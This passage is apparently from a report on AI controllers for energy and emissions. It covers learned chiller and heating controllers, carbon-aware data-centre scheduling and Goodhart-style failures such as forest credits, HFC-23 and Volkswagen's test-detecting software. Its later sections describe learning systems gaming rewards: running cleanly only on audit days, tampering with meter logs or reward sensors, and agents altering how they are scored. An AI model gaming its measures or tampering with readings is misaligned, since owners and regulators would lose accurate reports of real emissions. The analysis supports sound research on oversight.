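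The AI controller saved the most energy in cool weather and at low loads, when the machines had spare capacity and it had more options to choose from. The tests ran as the weather changed between warm and cool, so savings over a hot summer would probably be smaller. But Trane had tuned its own controller before the test, and an ordinary plant might have gained more.

The learned controller kept to the 24 limits most of the time and broke them about as often as the rule-based controller did. Some limits were so tight that neither controller could meet them, and some combinations of limits left no permitted action. The engineers traced these conflicts and worked with Trane to relax the limits. Relaxing limits this way seems reasonable for comfort limits that building managers had never had to write down, but it would be bad practice for a carbon budget.

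There were problems with the data throughout. Sensors stuck, jumped, drifted or gave impossible values, and some used different units from the limits they were meant to check. The worst problem was that the old controller always did much the same thing in the same conditions, which even years of flawless readings would not have solved. Networks trained on its records learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load while ignoring the settings, so they couldn't be used to choose a setting even though their predictions were accurate on the records.

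The engineers responded by selecting the inputs by hand and testing each network against known physical relationships, such as the waste from running too many chillers at low load. They trained the networks only on data from days when the learned controller was running, although they had about ten times as much data from the old controller. Hand-written rules, rather than the networks, set the number of chillers, because a chiller may switch on or off at most once in two hours and the networks forecast only 15 minutes ahead. The tests were too short to show what each measure contributed, so the 9% and 13% results reflect learning and the engineers' rules together.

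The controller kept a thermometer reading within its limit, whether or not that reading matched the water's actual temperature. The limit of 45 °F applied to a thermometer in the shared supply pipe, and a chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the shared reading to exactly 45 °F and saved energy. This was the right adjustment if the shared thermometer was accurate. If it had been reading 2 °F too low, the controller would have learned the same setting, and the water would have been too warm while the recorded temperature stayed within the limit.

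Studies without live operation report larger savings. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha, 2025) reports a 28% saving for four chillers at an Australian university, from 92 MWh to 66 MWh over two months. The controller was trained and tested with models fitted to past data, and the paper doesn't describe it running the chillers. Average efficiency was 8.8 units of cooling per unit of electricity, against 8.0 under the old rules, which would account for a saving of only about 9%. Most of the rest would have to come from supplying roughly a fifth less cooling. The old rules may have supplied more cooling than needed, but a live test would show whether people in the nine buildings noticed the reduction.

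### The ETA factory

Lademann and colleagues analyse a trial at the ETA Research Factory in Darmstadt, Germany, that allows a direct comparison between simulated and real results. A controller trained entirely in simulation replaced the usual rules for running the factory's heating network, which has a gas boiler, hot-water storage and two gas-fired units that produce both heat and electricity.

| Measure | Simulation (90 days), rules → learned | Real plant (3 days), rules → learned |
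|---|---|---|
| CO2 per kWh | 266.2 → 242.3 g (−9%) | 279.6 → 275.8 g (−1.4%) |
| Operating cost per kWh | 8.8 → 7.2 cents (−18%) | 8.3 → 8.6 cents (+4%) |
| Shortfall below target temperature | 1.1 → 0.9 K | 1.1 → 3.5 K |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7 → 72.1% | 74.7 → 72.4% |

In the real plant, the learned controller performed worse on cost, temperature and efficiency, and kept only a small part of the CO2 saving. Even that may not be an improvement, because the controller delivered heat further below the required temperature.

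In both settings, the learned controller used the storage constantly, switched it frequently between charging and discharging, and never ran the second heat-and-power unit. This kept temperatures steadier but did not take advantage of low-price hours. Lademann and colleagues suggest as likely causes that the controller received no forecasts of prices or demand, that the reward may have put too little weight on long-term savings, and that discounting made later savings count for less.

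Those causes explain why the controller missed savings, but it missed them in simulation too. The drop between simulation and reality seems to come from the simulator. Its designers had calibrated it against the real plant, but its totals over a two-day check were still off by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. Several calibrated values were also at the edge of their permitted range, which suggests another error in the model or the measurements. The reward penalised temperature shortfalls by a fixed weight, which was enough in simulation.

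Three days is a very short test. The plant's starting state also differed between the two real runs, and a run that begins with a tank full of hot water needs less gas. Dividing by the energy delivered removes some of this effect, but a difference of 1.4% could easily be due to chance, though the larger temperature shortfall is less likely to be.

DeepMind's controller avoided the simulator problem because it learned from the plant it controlled, but the data came in slowly over months and was sometimes poor. The Darmstadt researchers plan to try learning from operating data next.

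### Moving computing to cleaner hours

A data centre can also change when it uses electricity. *Carbon-Aware Computing for Datacenters* (Radovanović, Koningstein and colleagues, 2021) describes Google's system for delaying work that can wait up to a day, such as video processing. Search, maps and cloud customers' machines run as usual.

Each day the system forecasts the next day's demand for computing and obtains hourly forecasts of average carbon intensity. An optimiser then sets an hourly cap on the computing that each cluster, a group of thousands of machines, may do. When the cap is low, flexible jobs wait in a queue. The optimiser chooses caps to minimise

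λ_e × (forecast emissions) + λ_p × (peak power)

summed over all clusters. λ_e is a price per kilogram of CO2 and λ_p a price per megawatt of peak demand. Without the peak term, the optimiser could crowd so much work into the cleanest hours that Google would need more machines.

Google's system puts a price on carbon emissions but doesn't limit them. It does limit electrical load. The chance that a cluster exceeds the load at which its circuit breakers might trip must stay below a small bound, and at some sites the sum of the clusters' peaks must stay within the electricity contract. The system's caps must also leave enough capacity for the whole day's work. Google aims for flexible work to run short of capacity on no more than about one day a month. If demand comes close to the daily total a cluster's caps allow two days in a row, the system can stop capping that cluster for a week.

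Google tested the effect of the carbon-aware caps with a randomised experiment, which is rare in this field. For two months from February 2021, a coin toss decided each day whether each cluster would follow the caps. Across one campus, clusters that followed them used 1–2% less power in the hours with the highest carbon intensity.

Individual clusters can do much better. On one day, a cluster with predictable demand halved its flexible work in the hours with the dirtiest electricity and used 8% less power for six hours. Another had so little flexible work that its power use hardly changed. On any given day, about 10% of clusters are too full or have too little data for the system to adjust their workloads.

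Radovanović and colleagues do not say how many tonnes this saved, and warn that multiplying the change in power by the carbon intensity may give the wrong answer. As a rough guide to scale, suppose the factory in the running example moved 1.5% of its electricity use from the six dirtiest hours of each day to hours when emissions were 0.20 tonnes per MWh lower. It would move about 37 MWh a year and save 7.5 of the 1,000 tonnes it needs to save, calculated at average emission rates.

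When Google allowed deeper and longer cuts, some jobs moved to other clusters instead of waiting. The original cluster's energy use fell, but emissions elsewhere could have gone up or down. *Google data centers shift their computations to cleaner times and locations*, a page by Electricity Maps, which supplies the forecasts, describes a version that deliberately moves work between regions. The page gives no measured savings.

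Estimates of what shifting could achieve depend heavily on how much work can wait. *Let's Wait Awhile* (2021), which uses the German grid as an example, classifies jobs by the features that let them be rescheduled. *Carbon Explorer* (2022) estimates the potential by moving flexible work from the dirtiest hours to the cleanest until none is left to move or the servers are full. It illustrates this with a data centre that has a maximum of 17.6 MW and can delay a tenth of each hour's work by up to a day. It also warns that running more work in clean hours may require extra servers.

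Possible savings were 34% in the British simulation, counted at average rates, and under 6% in the Texas simulation, counted across the whole grid. Google measured a 1–2% change in power during some hours, which isn't directly comparable but suggests that real savings are nearer the low end.

### Data centres that cut power on request

Grid capacity is a limit on a rate, like the factory's 2-megawatt connection. Utilities usually plan as if every data centre will draw full power during the hours of the year when the grid is most strained, so new data centres can wait years for lines and substations. Several companies are testing whether data centres can commit to using less power in those hours.

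*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial on 256 AI chips in a commercial data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. Software from the start-up Emerald AI sorted jobs into four tiers, which allowed average slowdowns of 0%, 10%, 25% or 50%. It could lower the chips' power limits, pause jobs or give them fewer chips. On two days in May 2025, it cut the cluster's power by 25% for three hours while demand on the local grid peaked. The utilities had set the size and length of the cut, and the software had to avoid a surge afterwards. In 33 experiments, the software met every power target and kept every job within its permitted slowdown.

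Before the experiments, researchers chose the jobs and measured how each responded to reductions in power. In the four job mixes they designed, 56% to 100% of the machines ran jobs that the software was allowed to slow down. A data centre that mostly answers live requests would have much less work that could be slowed down.

*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial in London, which ran a 130-kilowatt cluster for five days, this time without telling the power-control software when jobs would start or finish. The grid company National Grid and EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, sent 22 requests containing more than 200 power targets, some with no warning, and the cluster met them all. In a replay of a 2019 lightning strike that had reduced generation in Britain, the cluster cut its power use by about 30% within 40 seconds.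 Other cuts, of 10% to 40%, lasted between two and ten hours. The cluster also followed a carbon signal that changed every five minutes, though the paper gives no figure for CO2 saved.

They also moved work between two 60-kilowatt clusters, in Virginia and Illinois. When the Virginia cluster reduced its power use for three hours, a tenth of the requests moved to Illinois, where power use rose by 3.1 kilowatts. Users in Virginia would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for a reply to begin. The requests came from a benchmarking program, although they are described as live traffic in the article's introduction.

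Emerald AI sells the software and employs 10 of the Phoenix study's 15 authors and 13 of the London study's 18. Utilities helped set the targets, which gives some protection against easy tests, and in London separate rack meters checked the chips' own power readings. Size is a more serious limit, because a 100-megawatt data centre is about 770 times larger than the London cluster and its cooling and electrical systems also have to respond. Emerald's software uses a trained model to predict power, but in Phoenix hand-written rules chose which jobs to slow, so the trials provide little evidence about whether a learned policy would keep to a power limit by itself.

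Google, Nvidia and Emerald AI founded the AI Energy Management Alliance in September 2026 with 18 launch partners, including Anthropic and National Grid (Stan, 2026, *Google and Nvidia launch alliance for flexible data centres*). The alliance wants grid operators to offer faster connections to data centres that can cut their demand, and to judge those data centres by results, such as how quickly they respond.

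Emerald's chief executive makes larger claims in an opinion article, *Data centers can be good citizens* (Sivaram, 2026). He says that Google can already reduce its demand across the United States by roughly a gigawatt, and that his company and Nvidia have completed six demonstrations. He also announces a flexible data centre of nearly 100 megawatts in Virginia, due to start later in 2026. These are company statements without supporting measurements. He reports that in June the federal energy regulator told six regional grid operators to make room for large customers that accept limits on their power in return for a faster connection.

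A data centre can stay within the grid's limit and still raise emissions. The alliance counts on-site generation as a form of flexibility, so a site could meet a request to cut its grid demand by starting gas or diesel generators. The grid's meter would record a cut whether the site used less power or generated its own.

Faster connections also mean more data centres. Colangelo and colleagues cite estimates that the United States could add up to 100 GW of data-centre capacity on its existing grid if those sites cut their power by about a quarter for up to 200 hours a year. The cuts would save about 5 terawatt-hours a year, but at full load the new sites would use about 870 terawatt-hours a year, roughly twice what all data centres worldwide used in 2024. At 0.40 tonnes of CO2 per MWh, the rate used for the example factory, that would emit around 350 million tonnes of CO2 a year.

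Sivaram would reply that developers who can't get a grid connection are already building their own power supply. If that supply burns gas, connecting the same site to a cleaner grid could lower emissions. The climate effect therefore depends on how many of these data centres would have been built anyway, which none of the trials could measure.

### What each system bounded

The cases look more alike when sorted by the kind of limit involved.

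| Case | Energy or carbon per unit of service | Local operating limit |
|---|---|---|
| Google's cooling, 2016 and 2018 | Company reported large savings | Safe operating conditions for the cooling plant |
| DeepMind and Trane | About 9% and 13% less energy | 24 measurements, mostly within limits |
| Australian campus, on past data | 28% less energy | Water temperature and chiller load, with some breaches at low load |
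| ETA factory, real plant | 1.4% less CO2 per kWh | Storage temperature, with a larger shortfall than before |
| Google's scheduling | Carbon effect not calculated | Circuit breakers and contracted power |
| Phoenix and London trials | Not the main aim | Requested power level, met every time |
| Virginia and Illinois | Not the main aim | Power cap in Virginia, with some load moved to Illinois |

No system in the table had to keep its total energy use or emissions under a fixed amount for a month or a year, so the table has no column for absolute totals. The efficiency figures in the middle column don't limit the total.

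It would be easy to add a constraint to Google's optimiser that keeps forecast emissions within what remains of the year's budget. But the optimiser must also schedule the whole day's work, and once the budget is tight enough, no schedule satisfies both constraints. The chiller controllers would face the same conflict between a cap on energy and a limit on temperature. In all these systems, the operator treats the demand for cooling, heat or computing as given, or at most lets the software postpone it.

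If the example factory matched DeepMind's better result and cut its entire electricity use by 13%, it would still emit 3,480 tonnes. To get down to 3,000 tonnes, the owner would have to find cleaner electricity or let the controller cut work that uses about 1,200 MWh.

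## How environmental targets have been met without the intended result

The plant's owner could also buy renewable energy certificates for the last 1,200 MWh. Each certificate records that a wind or solar farm has produced one MWh, and a company that buys it may report zero emissions for one MWh of its own use. If certificates cost €1 each, spending €1,200 would lower the plant's recorded emissions to 3,000 tonnes, but the power stations would probably emit as much as before. Companies have met many environmental targets in similar ways, sometimes by fraud but often within the rules.

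### Four kinds of proxy failure

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind the law: selection on noise, where the best scores are partly luck; extreme values, where the measure stops tracking the goal; broken causal links, where an action changes the measure without the expected effect on the goal; and adversaries, who exploit the measure for their own ends. Manheim and Garrabrant call selection on noise unavoidable, because every inexact measure contains some error. The four mechanisms often occur together, and several of the cases below involve more than one.

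### Forest credits

In an avoided-deforestation project, a developer protects a forest and sells one credit for each tonne of CO2 that this keeps out of the air. The number of credits depends on a subtraction:

credits = forecast emissions without the project − observed emissions

Forest carbon projects receive credits for the difference between the forest loss forecast without the project and the loss that actually occurs. Satellites can measure the actual loss, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the project. For years, developers could choose among several forecasting methods, and a higher forecast of loss gave them more credits.

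Thales West and colleagues (2023), in *Science*, compared each of 26 forest carbon-offset projects in six countries with a weighted mix of similar unprotected areas. They found that most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. Eighteen projects had published enough data to count credits. Their forecasts implied 89 million credits, but the comparison supported only 5.4 million, about 6%.

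Verra, the organisation that runs the main standard for these credits, disputed the choice of comparison areas. Another peer-reviewed study, by Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues (2022), matched small patches of forest inside and outside 40 projects and found 47% less deforestation inside. The two results can both be true if developers forecast too much deforestation. Suppose a developer forecasts the loss of 1,000 hectares, but only 100 would have been lost without the project, and the project cuts that to 50. The project has halved deforestation, but it earns credits for 950 hectares after saving 50. In 2023 Verra adopted a new method under which it supplies the baseline data itself.

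Credits can be inflated even if the baseline is right on average, as in California's forest programme, which gives landowners credits at the start for forest that holds more carbon than a regional average. Suppose forests in a region hold an average of 100 tonnes per hectare, with a standard deviation of 20 tonnes, and only owners with above-average forests enrol. They receive credits for about 16 tonnes per hectare without changing anything. This is selection on noise, as when the controller picks the hour with the lowest forecast, but here landowners and developers do the selecting and profit from the error. Badgley and colleagues (2022) compared projects with forests of similar species instead of the broad regional averages. They estimated that 29% of the credits they analysed, representing 30 million tonnes of CO2, did not reflect real climate benefits.

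### Power usage effectiveness

Data-centre operators often report power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is

PUE = total energy used by the site / energy used by its computing equipment

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses, so the lowest possible value is 1. Targets for lowering PUE are intended to reduce wasted energy, and the ratio does capture savings in cooling. But *Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Dynamic Management of Computing and Cooling Energy* (2023) points out that PUE gets worse when an operator saves computing energy and cooling stays the same. For example, a site with 10 MW of computing and 3 MW of cooling and other overheads has a PUE of 1.30. If it switches off 2 MW of idle servers and its overheads don't change, its total falls from 13 to 11 MW, but its PUE rises to 1.38. If it instead doubles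 its computing to 20 MW and needs 5 MW of overheads, its PUE improves to 1.25 while its total almost doubles.

The ratio can also improve when energy use shifts from cooling to computing equipment. In the same study, raising a fixed cooling temperature from about 18 °C to 24 °C lowered PUE from 1.37 to 1.23. Warmer air saves cooling energy, but it can make server fans, which count as computing equipment, work harder. If cooling fell by 0.5 MW and the fans used 0.6 MW more, the example site would use 0.1 MW more in total and report a PUE of 1.24.

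PUE also becomes less informative at extreme values, as it approaches its minimum of 1. Overheads take half the electricity at a PUE of 2, so improving the ratio usually saves a lot, but they take only 9% at 1.1. Google's reported PUE fell from 1.10 in 2020 to 1.09 in 2024, which saved less than 1% of its data centres' electricity. Over the same period, their total use more than doubled, from 14.4 to 30.8 million MWh. Most of that growth came from demand for computing, which PUE was not designed to limit.

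DeepMind trained its 2016 cooling system to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data centre's total energy use to the energy used by its computing equipment. This was a reasonable target because the system could not change how much computing the servers did. A controller that also scheduled the computing could improve PUE by keeping idle servers switched on, even though this would use more energy. A simple remedy is to report total energy use alongside PUE, as the European Union has required large data centres to do since 2024.

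### Certificates and company climate targets

Many companies promise to cut emissions from purchased electricity in line with the Paris Agreement. If they track progress with the market-based figure, they can meet this target by buying certificates, which wind farms sell separately from their electricity. For much of the 2010s, companies in the United States could buy certificates for around a dollar per MWh. That adds little to a wind farm's income from power, so it rarely determines whether anyone builds another one. A certificate does show that a wind farm generated electricity, but a company that buys one to lower its reported emissions has little effect on how much is generated.

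Bjørn and colleagues (2022), in *Nature Climate Change*, measured how renewable energy certificates affected the reported emissions of 115 companies with approved climate targets. The companies' reported emissions from electricity fell by 31% between 2015 and 2019. Without the reductions claimed through certificates, the fall was 10%, too slow for the 1.5 °C goal. The researchers calculated that if the trend continued, 42% of the promised reductions would not happen in the real world.

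The researchers found the gap by recalculating figures that the companies had published, so it could arise without any company hiding anything. Long-term contracts to buy power from a new wind farm are different because they can help the developer get a loan. The dispute over hourly matching in the GHG Protocol is largely about how to distinguish purchases that lead to new clean power from those that don't.

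### HFC-23

HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a gas used in air conditioning and as a raw material for plastics. Under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a United Nations scheme, projects in developing countries could earn credits for cutting emissions and sell them to polluters in rich countries. HCFC-22 factories installed equipment to destroy their HFC-23, which they would otherwise have released. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) reports that 19 such projects had received credits for 540 million tonnes of CO2 by July 2015. HFC-23 projects had received about a third of all the credits issued under the scheme.

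Making HCFC-22 creates HFC-23 as waste, and this waste became valuable because each tonne destroyed earned 11,700 credits. A very efficient factory produces 1.37 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22, and a poorly run one produces more than 4. Each tonne of HCFC-22 therefore earned 160 credits at a rate of 1.37% and 351 at 3%. With credits at €10, a factory running at the lower rate would earn about €1,900 less per tonne of HCFC-22 than one running at 3%. Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010) put the profit from credits at up to five times the profit from selling HCFC-22.

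Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of adversarial failure a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story about colonial India in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed the snakes.

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA, 2010) described a submission by campaigners, based on the factories' own filings, showing that many produced about as much waste HFC-23 as was eligible for credits. Two had produced less while they could not claim credits, and more once they could. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011), a peer-reviewed analysis of the project data, also found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods without credits. The scheme had rules meant to prevent this, including limits on how much gas could earn credits, but the factories treated those limits as targets.

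*The Curious Case of HFC-23*, by the environmental group NRDC, reported at the time that the scheme's board had stopped issuing credits to the projects while it reviewed the rules. The board later lowered the waste rate that could earn credits to 1%, and the European Union banned HFC-23 credits from its carbon market from May 2013. NRDC also reported that the payments subsidised HCFC-22, which damages the ozone layer, and that the lower price discouraged its users from switching to alternatives.

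How much the scheme harmed the climate is less clear. Munnings and colleagues studied 12 projects in China and Mexico from 2006 to 2013 and compared two errors: credits that did not correspond to any real reduction, and gas that factories destroyed without receiving credits because the baselines were cautious. They found that the two nearly cancelled out, leaving little effect on net emissions. This is a discussion paper, and its result depends on an estimate of what the factories would have produced without the scheme. It also doesn't contradict Schneider, because the factories could have made extra waste for money even if the scheme as a whole had little effect on net emissions.

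The limits on the CDM factories were a poor incentive, but they did cap the damage. Three projects in Russia earned credits for HFC-23 and another potent gas, SF6, under a related scheme called Joint Implementation. In 2011 they removed the safeguards from their project documents and raised gas production to unprecedented levels, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*. The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) estimated that credits worth about 600 million tonnes across Joint Implementation may not represent actual reductions.

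### Paying for electricity that nobody saved

Demand-response programmes pay electricity users to consume less than a baseline when the grid is short of power. As with forest credits, the baseline is an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. *Limiting gaming opportunities on incentive-based demand response programs* (2018) warns that users who manipulate this estimate can produce illusory reductions.

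The US energy regulator found that a paper mill in Rumford, Maine, had collected payments for reducing its use of grid electricity without making a real reduction. The mill normally generated most of its own electricity, but it turned its generator down and bought more from the grid while the payment programme was measuring its baseline. It then returned to normal operation and was paid for the difference. In 2013 its owner agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return about $2.8 million.

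Software that learns each customer's baseline does not necessarily solve this problem. *Online Learning for Incentive-Based Demand Response* (2023) notes that customers then have a reason to mislead the algorithm, because their behaviour today affects the baseline it estimates for them tomorrow.

### Volkswagen

US law limits how much nitrogen oxide (NOx), a pollutant that harms the lungs, a car may emit per mile. Regulators checked compliance mainly by running cars through a fixed sequence of speeds in a laboratory. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected this test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* states that on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx, or up to nine times for models with larger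 engines.

The laboratory instruments accurately measured the right gas, but the cars' software could identify the test conditions, so repeating the test would have produced the same reassuring result. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, who had not set out to find fraud, put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Their results, published in 2014, showed that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally complied. California's regulator then ran its own tests, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models.

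That month the EPA added screening for such software to its checks. The European Union later made road tests part of its approval process. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2017 and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil claims. Repairing the cars took longer, and in September 2017 regulators rejected the company's proposed fix for some manual Passats.

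### Sulphur dioxide from power stations

The Acid Rain Program, which the US Congress created in 1990, did much better. Sulphur dioxide (SO2) from coal-fired power stations was making rain acidic and damaging lakes and forests. The programme began with the dirtiest stations in 1995 and covered most of the others from 2000. Each station had to hand in one allowance for every ton of SO2 it emitted. The government capped the number of allowances it issued, at 8.95 million a year from 2010, enough to cover about half of what power stations emitted in 1980. Companies could trade allowances or save them for later.

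Instruments in the chimneys measure SO2 and gas flow throughout the year and report hourly figures. The rules deal with several of the data problems that the plant's controller faces. Operators must test the instruments against a reference method and scale up the readings of any that read low. They must fill any gap in the readings with a high value, which gets higher the longer and more frequent the gaps are. A company therefore gains nothing from a faulty monitor. A company without enough allowances to cover its emissions owed $2,000 per excess ton, adjusted for inflation, at a time when an allowance often cost less than $200, and had to make up the shortfall from the next year's allowances.

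Power stations' SO2 emissions fell from 15.7 million tons in 1990 to about 5 million in 2010, and almost every company complied. A separate network of rain collectors showed that the rain also became less acidic. By 2020, sulphate in rain over the eastern states had fallen by well over half.

The programme was not the only cause of the fall in emissions. Cheaper rail transport had made low-sulphur coal from the western states more attractive, and later rules and cheap natural gas cut emissions further. The voluntary part of the programme was also weak. In the early years, owners could volunteer extra power stations and receive allowances based on past emissions. The economist Juan-Pablo Montero found in 1999 that many of these stations had already cut their emissions for other reasons, so their owners received allowances they didn't need. This is the same selection effect as in California's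 forests.

| Case | What the measure recorded | Fixed total? | What revealed or checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest credits | Forest loss compared with a forecast | No | Comparison with unprotected forest |
| PUE | Ratio of two meter readings | No | The site's total energy use |
| Energy certificates | Purchases | Only on paper | Recalculation without certificates |
| HFC-23 | Gas destroyed compared with a baseline | No, only limits on credits | The factories' own production records |
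| Volkswagen | Exhaust during a known test | No, a limit per mile | Instruments on the road |
| Acid Rain Program | SO2 in the chimney, all year | Yes | Audited monitors and rain collectors |

Direct measurement was not enough by itself. Volkswagen's exhaust and the HFC-23 factories' waste were both measurable, and a PUE can be accurate. The Acid Rain Program continuously measured the pollutant itself and counted it against a total that didn't depend on a forecast. Its penalty mattered because the measurements made a breach easy to prove. Volkswagen also faced large penalties, but for years it had good reason to think nobody would notice its breach.

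This is one success against several failures, so it can't show which feature mattered most. The problem was also unusually suited to the method, because there were at most a few thousand large chimneys and instruments could measure the pollutant at the source. The plant in the running example uses electricity whose emissions occur at power stations. A government that wanted the same reliability would do better to cap the power stations, where monitors already record both CO2 and SO2, than to cap their customers.

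### Learning systems and energy rewards

Published cases of a learning system exploiting an energy or environmental reward are rare. Designers more often describe exploits they foresaw and removed.

Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, built a controller for the chilled-water valves that cool hotel rooms. Its reward includes a penalty for energy use above a target, but they set the bonus for using less than the target to zero. A controller could earn such a bonus by closing the valves and letting the rooms overheat. The comfort penalty might not prevent this, because it stops growing once a room is 2 °C from its target temperature. Its weight is 0.4, so it can never subtract more than 0.4 points per step. If the energy bonus were larger than that, the controller would score higher by keeping a valve closed, however hot the room became.

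Jayawardana and Wu (2022), in *Learning Eco-Driving Strategies at Signalized Intersections*, trained simulated self-driving cars to save fuel at traffic lights. A car could lower fuel use at the junction by stopping at the start of the road and keeping other cars out, so they gave any such stop a reward of −100. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) describes a similar risk in running a power grid. If most steps bring a negative reward, an agent may learn to cause a blackout early because that ends the penalties. The study therefore uses a reward that is mostly positive. Neither paper reports an agent doing these things.

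Some less dramatic failures did occur. In Wang and colleagues' trials with underwater vehicles, rewarding small thruster commands increased power use in six of twelve cases. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024) found that agents in simulated buildings let temperatures leave the comfort range when this was "ultimately profitable for the agent". Many of the breaches were small. Some of the larger ones, up to about 2.4 °C, occurred because an agent adapted badly to the summer temperature range, which is a learning failure rather than an exploit.

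Ali and colleagues also report that the simulator they first used for training confused cause and effect. It made predictions by looking up similar moments in the building's records, where open valves coincide with hot rooms because the old controls open the valves when rooms get hot. For some equipment, the simulator therefore predicted that opening a valve would heat the room. On 26 of 45 units, it also predicted that energy use would fall as valves opened, although the two rose together in the real data. An agent could have learned to "save" energy by opening valves. The researchers corrected the energy model and later replaced the simulator with training on recorded data. Their controller has so far only made recommendations that the hotel's system doesn't carry out, so its reward hasn't been tested in use.

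The small number of published cases is weak evidence that exploits are rare. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, 16 of them previously undocumented. Researchers mostly share such stories informally. An engineer who notices a controller overheating rooms will probably fix the reward and carry on, and a company has little reason to publish the episode. Few learned energy controllers run in real plants anyway, and those that do usually choose from a short list of approved settings.

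### What changes when the optimiser is software

Volkswagen's engineers cheated on emissions tests deliberately, but a learning system could produce a similar result without any intent to cheat. Suppose the designers of a plant's controller penalise emissions only on the four days a year when an auditor visits, and the controller has access to the date. Training would lead it to run cleanly on those days and at full production on all the others, even though it had no concept of an audit. Similarly, a controller rewarded for credit income in an HCFC-22 factory would tend to raise the waste rate if its settings allowed it.

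The other three kinds of proxy failure don't require a motive, even among people. Manheim and Garrabrant expect all of them to matter more with AI, since the damage depends on how hard someone optimises the measure. On the adversarial kind, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the language models in its experiments as too weak to manipulate a measure actively, but says later systems might become capable of it. Models have improved a great deal since then. However well it optimises, a chiller controller that can control only 12 settings can't buy certificates or rewrite the rules of a carbon market, as the people in these cases could. A general-purpose AI agent with access to a company's purchasing system might be able to buy certificates.

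Penalties carry over least well from companies to AI controllers. The $2,000 fine worked because companies wanted to keep their money, but it would affect a controller only if its designers included the fine in the reward. Even then, the fine would be just another cost to weigh against profit. Fining the owner still helps, because the owner chooses the objective and decides how much to spend on checking it. Fixed totals and independent instruments carry over better because they work the same way whether a person or a program runs the plant.

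Investigators can also test software in ways they could not test a factory. Regulators could not observe how an HFC-23 factory would have run in 2008 without credits, but engineers can run a copy of a controller through the same simulated year with and without the reward for saving carbon. They can also hide the date, or change the conditions that mark a test, and see whether the controller behaves differently. The owner has to be willing to allow these tests. In most of the cases described here, the people who chose the measure or benefited from it had little reason to check whether meeting it produced the intended result, and outsiders discovered that it did not.

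## Checking compliance when the system can affect its own readings

A controller rewarded for low emissions readings can lower them by cutting emissions or by changing what the meter records. Alignment researchers use the term reward tampering for interference with the measurement or with the program that turns it into a reward. An owner who checks compliance using only the readings that determine the reward can't tell whether emissions actually fell.

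### Two routes to a better reading

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the problem with causal diagrams, in which an arrow means that one thing can affect another. The plant's owner has this chain in mind:

action → emissions → sensor → reward

When the controller runs the furnace less, emissions fall, the meter shows a lower reading and the reward rises. If the controller can also write to the meter's log, it can change the reading directly and raise its reward while emissions stay the same. Training depends only on the reward, so it reinforces either behaviour.

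If a diagram has no arrow from the controller's action to the sensor, the controller has no reason to tamper with the sensor. An arrow doesn't show that tampering will happen, because the controller might never discover the opportunity.

Everitt and colleagues use a small grid world to illustrate tampering. An agent earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. It can see only four squares, and it can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. The highest-scoring plan is to fill the view with pictures and walk to the goal area.

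A score can be misleading without any tampering. If the controller starts diesel generators that the grid meter doesn't cover, the meter still works correctly, and the owner can fix the problem by counting the diesel. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues that manipulating the measurement itself, also called wireheading, needs a different remedy, which is to design the system so that the agent can't control its reward signal.

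Even simple agents learn to tamper when it is easy. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested agents with bounded rewards on a grid-world task called DoorKey. The agents solved the task in 71 of 80 runs, but in only 2 of 80 when they also had an action that tampered with the reward. In a further test where tampering carried a small penalty, they solved it in 3 of 20 runs, compared with 20 of 20 without the action. Capping a reward, as some satisficing designs do, therefore doesn't remove the incentive to tamper. A factory scheduler rarely has such an easy way to tamper, but *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites several recent studies in which capable agents altered how they were scored.

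### Influence without interference

A large electricity user can also change its carbon figure without touching a meter. Suppose a grid supplies 10,000 MWh in an hour at an average of 0.35 tonnes per MWh, and a data-centre campus adds 1,000 MWh that causes 0.65 tonnes per MWh. Both rates are close to Shi and Yan's averages for January 2025. The new average is

(3,500 + 650) / 11,000 ≈ 0.377 tonnes per MWh

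The campus records 377 tonnes, and the other 273 tonnes it caused appear in other consumers' counts. In an hour when spare wind power could meet the extra demand, the campus would instead lower the average to 0.318, so a controller scored on tonnes per MWh could improve its score in that hour by using more electricity.

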